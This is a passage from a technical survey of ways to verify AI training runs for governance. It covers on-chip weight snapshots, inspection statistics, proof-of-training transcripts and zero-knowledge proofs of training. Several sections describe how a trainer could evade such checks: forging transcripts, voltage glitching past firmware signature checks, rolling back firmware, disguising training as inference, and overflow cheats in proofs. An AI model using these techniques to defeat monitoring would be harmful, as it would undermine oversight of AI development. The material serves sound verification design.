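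The example run is still too small for this method if the trainer has many other chips. With 100,000 chips in total, the auditor would need about 14,000 inspections for a 90% chance of finding one of the run's snapshots. An hour of secret training on the same 24 chips would leave no snapshot 90% of the time. The chips' remote reports could help with runs of several days, but not with a run that left no snapshots.

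Several chip owners could also contribute to a shared run, each using only a small part of its stock. To counter this, Shavit suggests treating all the world's chips as one stock. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as in the calculation above, catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector carried out 1,000 inspections a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

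All these figures assume that the auditor knows who owns each chip. Shavit proposes a directory that records each chip's owner, starting at the factory, because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Without such a directory, a trainer could run forbidden training on chips that no inspector knows about.

### Finding the true history behind a snapshot

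Once an inspector has found a snapshot, the trainer supplies a transcript, and the auditor must decide whether it describes the run that actually produced the shard. Shavit calls a method for this proof-of-training-transcript. It consists of rules the trainer follows while training and reporting, and a check the auditor carries out afterwards. The method must meet three requirements:

- The auditor accepts the true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
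- The check takes no longer than a time J.
- Nobody can use less than a computing time F to forge a transcript that the auditor is likely to accept.

A transcript counts as forged if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than a stated amount. A good method has a small J and a large F, so checking takes little compute and forging takes a lot.

Like proof-of-training-data, this is harder than proof-of-learning because the likely forger is the trainer itself. The trainer has the true transcript, needs to change only the parts it wants to hide, and may spend more computing time on the forgery than on the original run.

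The auditor also has less to compare. A snapshot of one chip in the example run records about 290 million weights and omits the other 6.7 billion. A trainer could try to invent a different model that agrees with the real one only on that shard. Shavit argues, without proof, that this would hardly make forgery easier. The invented weights would need a believable training history. At every step, they would also have to produce the inputs and gradients that lead to the shard's recorded values.

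The auditor has some advantages. Even if each weight were rounded to a single bit, a shard would have far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so a false training history will not produce the right one by chance. The trainer must also submit its transcript before it knows which tests the auditor will use. Auditors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. Committing to the data and settings in advance also helps, except in reinforcement learning.

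Nobody has found a method that is both efficient and provably secure. Choi and colleagues later developed tests for a closely related problem, proof-of-training-data, but these detect only large changes to the data, not small ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it may be impossible to know whether a transcript is the only feasible one. Baker and colleagues say that constraints such as securely logged values, including snapshots, could make forgery harder, but that it is unclear which constraints would be enough.

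Snapshots are useful even without a complete solution. A trainer can't simply leave out a long run, because it has to explain the hashes on its chips. But the auditor can trust that explanation only to the extent that its tests can detect forged transcripts.

### Finding the weights and recognizing training

The firmware needs the location of the weights in the chip's memory, which differs from one training program to another. Shavit suggests saving the regions where the trainer says the weights are, along with a copy of the program running on the chip. The auditor could later use the program to check whether the trainer told the truth. A stricter option is for a server the auditor trusts to check and sign each program before the chip may run it, much as Apple does for iPhone apps.

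Baker and colleagues describe a similar system in which the trainer declares the location of the weights and the chip's software checks it during the run. One clue is that chips regularly combine data related to the weights during training. Checking only what leaves the cluster at the end would not be enough, because a trainer could disguise the weights as harmless output. Baker and colleagues list reliably identifying weights and data as an open problem when the trainer is trying to hide them.

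The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which contain no neural network weights. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. Until one exists, some chips would have to be exempt, and the auditor could make no claims about those chips.

Researchers have since made progress with cooperative users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but notes that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports 98.2% accuracy using performance counters built into graphics chips, which a program reads once a second. That figure holds only if the counters are trustworthy, because a trainer who controls the software could send false readings. Scher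 and Thiergart point out that a state could also make its training look like ordinary use of a finished model. A state could accept this even if it made training 20% slower.

Shavit suggests that chips could avoid this problem by saving memory and code regardless of what they are running, leaving the auditor to sort the snapshots later. But the auditor would then need a reliable way to recognize training code.

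### What the pauses cost

During training, chips exchange results at every step, so when one chip freezes, the others may have to wait. In the example run, even if each of the 28 snapshots stopped the whole cluster for ten seconds, the total delay would be less than five minutes.

Pauses are a bigger problem for large clusters. With 100,000 chips and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a chip somewhere in the cluster would freeze every 8.6 seconds on average. If each freeze stopped the whole cluster for a second, the cluster would lose about 12% of its time. A run of that size could use a much lower snapshot rate, because inspectors would find evidence even if only a small fraction of its chips had a snapshot. However, a low rate would make smaller runs on the same kind of chip harder to detect.

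The length of each pause depends partly on how fast the chip can compute a hash. AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues for checking fine-tuning, speeds up hashing by cutting each array of numbers into equal chunks. The graphics chip hashes all the chunks at the same time, and an ordinary processor then joins the results and hashes them again. AFTUNE runs as ordinary software that the provider controls, whereas Shavit's design needs firmware that the trainer cannot change.

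### Tampering and older chips

The trainer keeps the chips in its own building and can attack them for as long as it likes. Modern chips can reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, but Petrie and Aarne describe a common way around this. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage exactly when the chip checks the signature, which can make the check pass by mistake. An attacker who extracts the chip's private key could instead sign false hashes. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

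A simpler trick is to run old firmware that lacks the logging function, then update it shortly before an inspection. Shavit would prevent this by having chips reject older firmware versions and prove remotely, well before any inspection, that they have installed the new version.

Shavit does not expect firmware protections alone to stop a government, so the design relies on inspectors finding traces of tampering afterwards. Most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, but a software attack may leave no such damage. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module, and that in 2024 alone researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. The auditor may also distrust the manufacturer, which could work with the trainer to build in a hidden way to turn off the logging.

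Petrie and Aarne look at other components that could read the chip's memory. Many NVIDIA graphics chips already contain a small management processor with full access to that memory. A network card can also read it, and a different company could make the card. A third option is a device in a spare server slot, but an attacker might feed it false data, and NVIDIA's current confidential computing mode blocks such access.

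Chips already in use are another obstacle. Some lack the necessary security features, and governments may not know where they are. If the manufacturers cooperated, a firmware update could reach many of the others fairly quickly, but it would not fix any weaknesses in the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

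Unmonitored chips therefore limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends seals and cameras, which could at least make tampering with existing chips easier to notice.

### How close it is to working

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of weight logging on chips as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. They also rated proof-of-training-transcript as medium and estimated that it would take one to three years. They thought logging was probably worth trying even on existing chips. In a later system, a chip might need a license that an authority renews only if the chip's snapshots match the trainer's declared activity.

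Baker and colleagues were more pessimistic about security in July 2025. They wrote that security features built into chips could give the clearest view of what the chips compute, but that determined states could probably get around them unless there was a major effort to improve or replace the hardware. They preferred to combine these features with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers.

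Ansari's April 2026 survey classes proof of training, including Shavit's snapshots, as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The survey puts counting operations on the chip, which a compute-threshold trigger would need, in the same category. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough.

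Some of the parts exist. Current chips can check firmware signatures, NVIDIA's H100 has counters for its operations, and AFTUNE can hash large arrays on a graphics chip. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype of a separate monitoring device, but it measures the chip's power use and does not save weights.

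## How a zero-knowledge proof covers a training step

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check training without the weights and data needed to re-run a segment, and without the hardware that the trainer cannot alter, which snapshots require. The trainer writes the training computation as a long list of equations and proves that it knows secret numbers that satisfy all of them. The auditor checks a short proof without seeing the numbers.

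### The exact claim

Cryptographers ask four things of such a proof:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both sides follow the protocol, the auditor accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the auditor accepts only with negligible probability, whatever the trainer does.
- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true.
- **Succinctness:** the proof is much smaller than the computation and much faster to check.

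*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that does not know the secrets but can produce a conversation that nobody can feasibly tell from a real one. If the auditor could have produced the conversation alone, it cannot have learned anything from it. The paper also notes that in many systems soundness holds only against trainers with limited computing power. Strictly speaking, these systems give arguments rather than proofs.

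Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, apply these ideas to training. They treat training as a public function C that turns data and random choices into a model, so that model = C(data, rand). A proof of training then consists of three algorithms:

- σ = Commit(data, rand)
- (model, σ′, π) = Prove(data, rand)
- accept or reject = Verify(σ, σ′, π)

Here σ is the commitment to the data and the random choices, σ′ is the commitment to the model, and π is the proof. Soundness means that once σ is fixed, nobody can feasibly make the auditor accept a model other than C(data, rand). Garg and colleagues also require the proof to grow more slowly than the training time.

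Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, who prove the training of decision trees instead of neural networks, write the claim as three equations:

C_M = Com(M; r), C_D = Com(D; ρ), M = Train(D)

The auditor sees only the two commitments, C_M and C_D. The trainer has to show that it knows a model M, data D and random values r and ρ that satisfy all three equations. Showing only that such values exist would not be enough, because someone with unlimited computing power could open some kinds of commitment to any data.

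The auditor must know which function Train is. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), both sides agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimizer and the learning rate. The proof therefore hides the weights and the data but not the model's design, which a leading developer may also want to keep secret. The proof also doesn't show whether the committed data are what the trainer says they are. To check this, Garg and colleagues suggest further proofs about the same commitments, for instance that the data set contains certain examples or that a particular answer came from the committed model.

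### From a training step to equations

These proofs work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Each addition or multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by p. The field has no ordinary fractions, so the trainer has to scale decimals up to whole numbers. Garg and colleagues multiply each number by 2^m to keep m binary digits after the point, and use the upper half of the field for negative numbers.

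For the one-weight network, a scale of 10 and the prime 1,009 keep the numbers readable. The weight 3 becomes W = 30, the right answer 10 becomes Y = 100, and the learning rate 0.1 becomes R = 1. The input x = 2 is already whole, so it can stay as it is. An error of −4 becomes −40, which the field stores as 969.

| Part of the step | Equation | With the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: compute the answer | P = W × x | 60 = 30 × 2 |
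| Compare with the right answer | E = P − Y | −40 = 60 − 100 |
| Backward pass: compute the gradient | G = E × x | −80 = −40 × 2 |
| Multiply by the learning rate and scale back | R × G = 10 × U + r, with r from 0 to 9 | 1 × (−80) = 10 × (−8) + 0 |
| Update the weight | W′ = W − U | 38 = 30 − (−8) |

The result, 38, stands for 3.8, as before. The fourth equation is necessary because R and G are each scaled by 10, so their product is scaled by 100. The trainer divides the product by 10 and drops the remainder r.

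These equations alone would let the trainer cheat, because they only have to hold modulo 1,009. Suppose the trainer sets r = 1 and U = −109. Then 10 × U + r is −1,089, which differs from −80 by exactly 1,009, so the two are equal in the field. The last equation then gives W′ = 139, and the trainer can falsely prove that the weight went from 3 to 13.9. To prevent this, the proof must also show that U lies in a range too small for the numbers to wrap around, such as −40 to 40.

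Melissaris and colleagues found soundness gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference, and warn that a trainer can cause overflows on purpose. The danger is greater in the small fields that make proofs faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the outputs of finished language models, uses a field of about 2^31 elements, while a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29. It therefore limits the size of both sides of every equation.

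A layer of a real network follows the same pattern, with matrices in place of single numbers. If X holds the layer's inputs, W its weights and Z its outputs, the main equations are

- forward pass: Z = XW
- gradient for the weights: G_W = XᵀG_Z
- gradient for the layer below: G_X = G_ZWᵀ
- update: W′ = W − ηG_W

where G_Z is the gradient that arrives from the layer above, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and η is the learning rate. Liao and colleagues prove these three phases for LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices, whose product it adds to them. The gradients for the two small matrices take two more matrix products.

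The trainer has to account for every intermediate value in these equations, not just the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total, and that the computation fits on one chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

### Checking a huge sum at one random point

Most of the computation in these equations is long sums. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised, lets an auditor check such a sum without adding it up.

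Take the polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y, with all arithmetic modulo 97. The trainer claims that its values over all combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 9. This is true, since g(0, 0) = 0, g(1, 0) = 2, g(0, 1) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 6. The protocol goes as follows:

1. The trainer adds up over y only and leaves x open as a variable X. It sends the result, 7X + 1.
2. The auditor checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 1 + 8 = 9. It then picks a random challenge, say 5, and computes 7 × 5 + 1 = 36. The trainer now has to prove that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
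3. The trainer sends g(5, Y) = 10 + 16Y.
4. The auditor checks that 10 + 26 = 36 and picks another challenge, say 7. This gives 10 + 16 × 7 = 122, which is 25 modulo 97.
5. The auditor computes g(5, 7) itself. It is 10 + 105 + 7 = 122, or 25, so the auditor accepts.

Now suppose the trainer claims that the sum is 10. It can't send 7X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so it sends a polynomial whose values add up to 10, such as 8X + 1. At the challenge 5 this gives 41, although the true value is 36. The trainer's next polynomial must therefore have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 41. It sends 10 + 21Y, which passes this check because 10 + 31 = 41. At the challenge 7 this gives 157, or 60 modulo 97. But g(5, 7) is 25, so the auditor rejects the proof.

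The trainer escapes only if a challenge happens to fall where the false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 97 in each round and 2 in 97 overall. According to Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, the general limit is

v × d / |S|

where v is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any one variable, and |S| is the number of possible challenges. Solberg draws the challenges from a larger field of about 2^124 elements, which makes the chance negligible.

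The auditor also has to check that each message is a polynomial of low enough degree, a condition that *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) identifies as essential to the soundness proof. Without this check, the trainer could replace the true polynomial, 7X + 1, with 7X + 1 + (1 − X^96). Modulo 97, the replacement equals 2 at X = 0 and agrees with 7X + 1 everywhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 10, but the auditor would fail to detect this for 96 of the 97 possible challenges.

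The auditor saves little work in this small example, but a sum over a million terms needs only 20 rounds, because each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms.

The trainer can also produce the proof without a live auditor by computing each challenge as a hash of everything it has sent so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Anyone can then check the proof later, but a dishonest trainer can also try different false messages in private until the hash gives a lucky challenge. With 97 possible challenges, this would take 97 tries on average. The field therefore has to be large enough to defeat someone who can compute an enormous number of hashes.

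Plain sumcheck is not zero knowledge, because the trainer's messages reveal something about g. Garg and colleagues mask the messages with a random polynomial q. The trainer commits to q, states its sum β, and only then receives a random number c. The trainer then runs sumcheck on c × p + q, where p is the secret polynomial with the claimed sum α, so the total has to be c × α + β. Solberg's proofs are not zero knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would reveal the secret weights of a closed model.

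### Why matrix products suit the method

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, which is the form that sumcheck handles. The trainer only has to turn its tables of numbers into polynomials. Take a model with two weights, (3, 5), and an example with two inputs, (2, 4). Its answer is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The line 3 + 2X equals 3 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1, so it contains both weights. The line 2 + 2X does the same for the inputs. The answer is then the sum over X = 0 and X = 1 of

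(3 + 2X)(2 + 2X) = 6 + 10X + 4X²

One round of sumcheck is enough. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 20, which add up to 26. At the challenge 5, its value is 156, or 59 modulo 97. The auditor now needs only one number from each list. At 5, the weight line is 13 and the input line is 12, and their product is also 156.

Larger tables need more variables, one for each binary digit of an entry's position. Cryptographers call the resulting polynomial a multilinear extension. To check a product Z = XY, Sun and colleagues have the auditor pick a random point (u, v) and run sumcheck on

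Z̃(u, v) = Σ_j X̃(u, j) × Ỹ(j, v)

where the tildes mark the extensions. If a single entry of Z is wrong, Z̃ differs from the correct polynomial at almost every point, so a random one will almost certainly expose it. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 takes about 69 billion multiplications. The sumcheck takes 12 rounds, and the trainer's work for it grows with the number of entries in the matrices, about 17 million each, instead of with the number of multiplications.

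*zkLLMPoT* describes a proof that goes backwards through the network, layer by layer. At each layer, a claim about one point of the output is reduced to two claims, one about a point of the layer's weights and one about a point of its input. That input is the output of the layer below, so the same step applies again. The auditor checks that the claim about one layer's input is the same claim that the next check starts from. Without this comparison, the trainer could supply unrelated proofs, each for a layer with different inputs.

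### Functions that are not sums and products

Neural networks also contain operations that do not reduce to a few additions and multiplications. One is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sun and colleagues handle it by having the trainer commit to two extra values for every number Z that goes in: its size Z′, and a sign bit S that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then cover both directions of training:

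- Z = Z′ × (2S − 1)
- A = Z′ × S
- G_Z = G_A × S

A is the output of ReLU, and G_A and G_Z are the gradients with respect to its output and input. For Z = −5, the trainer commits to Z′ = 5 and S = 0, which gives an output of 0 and passes no gradient back. The proof must also show that S is 0 or 1 and that Z′ is not negative. Otherwise, the trainer could choose the sign freely.

For curved functions such as exponentials, most systems use a lookup table. Both sides agree on a table of all valid pairs of input and output, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table. The proof compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the trainer looked up 1, 3 and 1. For a random β chosen by the auditor,

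1/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 1) = 2/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 3)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the trainer used that entry. If the trainer had used the value 4, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(β + 4), and the two sides would be equal for at most a few values of β. To look up pairs, the trainer first merges each pair into one number, input + α × output, where the auditor also chooses α.

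A table cannot list every number in a large field, so Liao and colleagues first round the input. With a scaling factor of 100, the input 1,237 becomes 12 with a remainder of 37. Three lookups show that the function's output for 12 is right, that 12 × 100 + 37 is a valid split, and that the remainder lies between −50 and 49.

The fractions are added modulo p, which gives the trainer another way to cheat in a small field. Modulo 97, a false value that the trainer looks up 97 times contributes 97/(β + 4), which is zero, so it doesn't affect the sum. Solberg's largest proof needs about 7 × 10^11 lookups in a field of about 2 × 10^9 elements, which is enough to repeat a false value p times. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups of fewer than p.

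Garg and colleagues use a different technique for rounding. The trainer simulates a calculation by more than a hundred imaginary parties, each holding a share of every number, and commits to what each party saw. The auditor opens a few of these records at random and checks that they are consistent. The opened records contain too few shares to reveal anything about the numbers. Rounding takes much less work this way than with equations, but a proof that used only this technique would be as large as the computation. Garg and colleagues therefore use it only for operations that are inefficient to express as equations.

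### Opening the weights and data at one point

At the end of every sumcheck, the auditor needs a value of a secret polynomial, such as the value of the weight line at 5. The auditor can't compute this value without the weights and can't simply trust the trainer to report it correctly. A polynomial commitment solves this by having the trainer commit to the polynomial in advance and later give its value at any requested point, with a short proof that the value comes from the committed polynomial.

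A Merkle tree can open only the items that the trainer put into it, here the weights 3 and 5, whereas a polynomial commitment can open the value 13 at the point 5, which depends on both weights but reveals neither outright. A false weight anywhere in the model would change almost all such values. Like a hash commitment, a polynomial commitment must be binding and hiding. Systems build these commitments from elliptic curves, as Sun and colleagues do, or from hash functions, as Garg and colleagues do.

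The same commitments tie the training examples to the declared data set. If each pass through the data uses a new order, the proof has to show that the trainer only reordered the examples. Garg and colleagues do this by comparing products. For the data set (7, 4, 9) and the random number 2, adding 2 to each item and multiplying the results gives 9 × 6 × 11 = 594, or 12 modulo 97, in any order. If the trainer replaces the 4 with a 5, the product becomes 693, or 14 modulo 97. To prove that the trainer used one particular order, Garg and colleagues also include each item's position in its factor.

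### One small proof for many steps

The example run has 100,000 steps, and 100,000 separate proofs would be a burden to store and check. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, combine them through recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can turn it into equations like any other. The proof for step 61,237 then covers two statements:

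- The committed weights after step 61,237 follow from the committed weights after step 61,236.
- The trainer holds a valid proof for the weights after step 61,236.

With recursion, each step's proof also covers the proof before it, back to the start of training. The auditor checks only the last proof, whose size does not depend on the number of steps. The trainer doesn't have to decide in advance how long the run will be. Each step must start from the commitment that the previous step ended with, so the trainer can't hide an update between declared steps.

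However, the trainer must prove the auditor's check again at every step, so the check has to be small. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reduce this overhead by merging commitments, which leaves fewer openings to check. Solberg reduced the check for one 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million hash operations to 4.2 million, but has built only parts of the recursive layer.

Sun and colleagues stack the matrices from many layers and training steps into one larger table and prove all the products together. This works because once the trainer has committed to every intermediate value, the proof doesn't have to follow the order of training. Stacking N products adds only about log N to the size of the proof. For the same reason, Melissaris and colleagues can check many decision trees in parallel, even though training has to build them one after another. But stacking requires the trainer to have the values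 from all the stacked steps available at once, whereas recursion lets it discard a step's values after proving that step.

### Who chooses the random numbers

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and the order of the batches. Many runs also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during a step. Private training adds random noise to the gradients so that the model does not reveal individual examples. If the equations accept any values for these random numbers, a trainer can cancel the effect of an unwanted example by switching off every unit while processing that example. The trainer could also set all the noise to zero and still prove that it was added.

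The equations must therefore derive every random choice from a single seed by a fixed rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include a committed schedule of seeds in their proposed training record. Committing to a seed prevents the trainer from changing it during the run, but the trainer can still try many seeds beforehand and commit to its favorite. Garg and colleagues' definition does not rule this out, because it assumes that the trainer commits honestly to the data and the random choices. They suggest that the auditor could generate the random numbers instead.

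For private training, however, the auditor must not know the noise, since anyone who knows it could subtract it. Instead, both sides can contribute to the seed. The trainer commits to a secret number, the auditor then publishes a random one, and the seed is a hash of the two. The proof shows that the trainer used this seed but keeps the seed secret. Neither side controls the seed, as long as the trainer cannot keep restarting the run until it gets one it likes.

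### Proofs use whole numbers, chips use floating point

The equations in these systems describe training with scaled whole numbers, while training chips use floating-point numbers. According to Melissaris and colleagues, this is because finite fields do not support floating-point arithmetic directly, and because floating-point results can vary between chips and compilers, which leaves no unique record to check. Garg and colleagues also replace the smooth curve in their simple classifier with three straight pieces, and acknowledge that their proof covers a slightly modified training algorithm.

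This kind of proof is exact, but only for the algorithm it covers. Suppose the trainer in the example run trains in floating point as usual, then proves a whole-number version of the run. Both runs start with the same weights, but over 100,000 steps rounding differences would drive the weights far apart, as they did when Jia and colleagues repeated a whole run. The proof would then certify a different model from the one the trainer releases.

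The trainer can avoid this by training in whole numbers from the start and releasing that model, though rounding may make the model less accurate. With one decimal place, an update of 0.04 either disappears or becomes 0.1. The scale therefore has to be fine enough for the smallest updates that matter, and a finer scale needs a larger field. Melissaris and colleagues found that their whole-number version of decision-tree training came within 1% of the ordinary version's accuracy on three data sets.

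The available figures for large language models come from running finished models. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.3% higher. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. Rounding may affect training more, because each step builds on the rounded results of the one before.

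The trainer could instead prove each step separately, starting from the weights its chips recorded and proving that a whole-number version of the step ends close to the next recorded weights. Errors would then not build up from one step to the next, but the auditor would again have to set a threshold, and a dishonest trainer could make any changes small enough to stay within it.

Whether the mismatch matters depends on the purpose of the proof. A customer who wants a model honestly trained on certain data can accept a whole-number algorithm if the model works well enough, but a regulator who wants to know what a cluster of chips did cannot. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the mismatch acceptable for proofs about a model's outputs but not for proofs of training, which aim to show that the chips carried out a specific sequence of operations. They propose, but have not yet built, a system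 that checks the floating-point operations themselves. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a single table can hold the exact result of an activation function for every input.

### Sumcheck with a tolerance

Bitan and colleagues (Eurocrypt 2026) adapt the sumcheck protocol to work directly with real or complex numbers. In each round, the auditor tests whether two values are close enough, rather than equal.

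This gives a dishonest trainer a new strategy. In the example above, the true sum is 9 and the honest first message is 7X + 1. Suppose the trainer claims 9.5 and sends 6.5X + 1.5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9.5. If the auditor's challenge is 0.9, the trainer's line gives 7.35 and the honest line gives 7.3, so the error has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05. Ordinary sumcheck would still catch the trainer, because it allows no error. With a tolerance, another lucky challenge could shrink the error enough to be accepted.

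Bitan and colleagues prove that this rarely succeeds if the tolerance δ is small enough compared with the error Δ that the auditor wants to catch. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most about

v × d / |S| + 2^v × ((v + 1) × δ / Δ)^(1/c)

where c is about 2d for complex numbers. The first term is the same as in ordinary sumcheck, and the second covers the gradual shrinking. The precision required is very high. For a sum of 2^30 products, the messages need 111 more bits of precision than the error the auditor wants to catch, and this only reduces the chance of missing a false claim to one half. With 227 bits, the chance falls below one in a billion. The 16-bit numbers used in training are far too coarse for this, so the trainer would have to recompute its sums much more precisely than its chips did.

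Bitan and colleagues covered single sums but not whole networks of operations. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to calculations with many layers of additions and multiplications. Its protocol always accepts an honest result within a distance Δ₀ of the exact answer, and almost always rejects a result further away than a larger distance Δ. To stop errors from growing from layer to layer, the protocol keeps every challenge on the complex unit circle and sets the tolerances backwards, starting from the input. The number of bits it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

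Such a proof compares the trainer's result with the exact mathematical answer, rather than with what a particular chip should have produced. Even when the trainer is honest, rounding errors grow so much over a long run that the protocol would have to cover short stretches of training. Bitan and colleagues also caution that a trainer who can choose the direction of each rounding error may be able to steer the result while staying within the permitted limits, so someone has to work out how far those errors could shift it.

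The approximate method also lacks some of the parts that make exact proofs short. Bitan and colleagues say that a complete system would need polynomial commitments that remain sound when values are only approximately right. Das and colleagues describe a zero-knowledge version, but its messages grow almost in proportion to the size of the secret input. For the example run, that input would include about 240 billion tokens of training data.

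## What zero-knowledge proofs of training have achieved and what they cost

Researchers have proved single training steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but those steps updated only small adapters added to the models. Proofs that cover updates to every weight have been limited to networks with at most tens of millions of parameters. To interpret a proving time, readers therefore need to know whether it covers one step or a whole run, whether it covers all the weights or only an adapter, and how many examples the batch contained.

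The table lists the main systems in order of publication. Kaizen comes from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. SUMMER proves the training of recurrent networks, which read text piece by piece and carry a memory forward. *VeriLoRA* presents the latest version of the zkLoRA design by Liao, Wang and colleagues.

| System | Model | What the figure covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
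| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, 1,024 inputs | Whole run, all weights | About an hour, plus work done in advance |
| zkDL (2023) | Eight layers, 10 million parameters | One step, all weights, 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 image network, 10 million parameters | One step, all weights, 16 images | 22 minutes |
| SUMMER (2025) | Recurrent network, 12 million parameters | One step, all weights | 70 seconds |
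| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Language model, size not reported | One step, adapter only | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | Language models, 3–13 billion parameters | One step, adapter only, one example | 122–249 seconds |

### Proofs that cover every weight

Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression model, a simple classifier with only about a thousand weights, one per input, on 262,144 records. They divided the proof into three phases. The trainer can complete the first before it has any data. The second depends on the data and took the trainer nearly an hour and the auditor a few seconds. The third depends on the model and took the trainer less than ten minutes and the auditor less than half a minute. The proof was smaller than 350 MB, less than a tenth of the size of the data.

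zkDL and Kaizen both handled 10 million parameters, yet Kaizen took more than a thousand times as long per step. Part of the gap comes from the network. VGG-11 slides small filters across each picture, so a single weight takes part in many multiplications per example. zkDL also runs on graphics chips, and Kaizen does extra work at every step to prove that the proof of the previous step was valid.

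With Kaizen, the auditor checks only one 1.36 MB proof for the entire run, which takes 103 milliseconds. Kaizen was 43 times faster than a general-purpose method of chaining proofs and reduced the extra memory needed for proving by a factor of at least 224. Even so, proving one pass through 50,000 pictures in batches of 16 would take about 48 days.

SUMMER also chains its proofs. Its proof is 165 KB, and the auditor can check it in 20 milliseconds. Proving was 8.5 times faster than with a general-purpose chaining method and used about a twelfth of the memory.

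ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues, proves the training of decision trees, which have no layers for gradients to pass back through, so its results do not carry over to language models. VeriDP proves that a trainer limited each example's influence on the model and added the promised noise. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving this took 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters. Even for a linear model with 17 parameters, proving a training step took 92 times as long as computing it.

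### Proofs of adapter training

Training an adapter is much easier to prove than training a full model because the original weights stay fixed, so the trainer commits to them once and reuses the commitment at every step. Verifiable Fine-Tuning used two to four chips with 80 GB of memory each, and the auditor could check a step in under 200 milliseconds. However, readers can't compare the system's speed with that of others without knowing the size of the model.

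Liao and colleagues tested VeriLoRA on six language models, using one 80 GB A100 chip. Committing to the original weights took 156–554 seconds and produced commitments of 136–233 MB. Each proof covered the forward pass through the whole model, the backward pass and the adapter update. The auditor checked each proof in 1.9–3.7 seconds.

It is hard to establish how much slower training is with zero-knowledge proofs. Liao and colleagues put the difference at about three orders of magnitude, but their figures for the smallest model, 122 seconds against 0.89 seconds, give a factor of only 137. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports a factor of 11,100 from running VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens.

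That second factor cannot be right for a whole step. The proof took 253 seconds, so the factor would mean that an ordinary training step took 23 milliseconds. Training an adapter takes about four operations per parameter for each token, or 5.7 × 10^13 in this case, and an A100 needs at least 0.18 seconds for that many at top speed. The 23 milliseconds may cover only one of the model's 32 layers. If the whole step took at least 0.18 seconds, the proof took at most about 1,400 times as long as the step. A factor of 1,000 is therefore a reasonable round number for adapters, though probably high.

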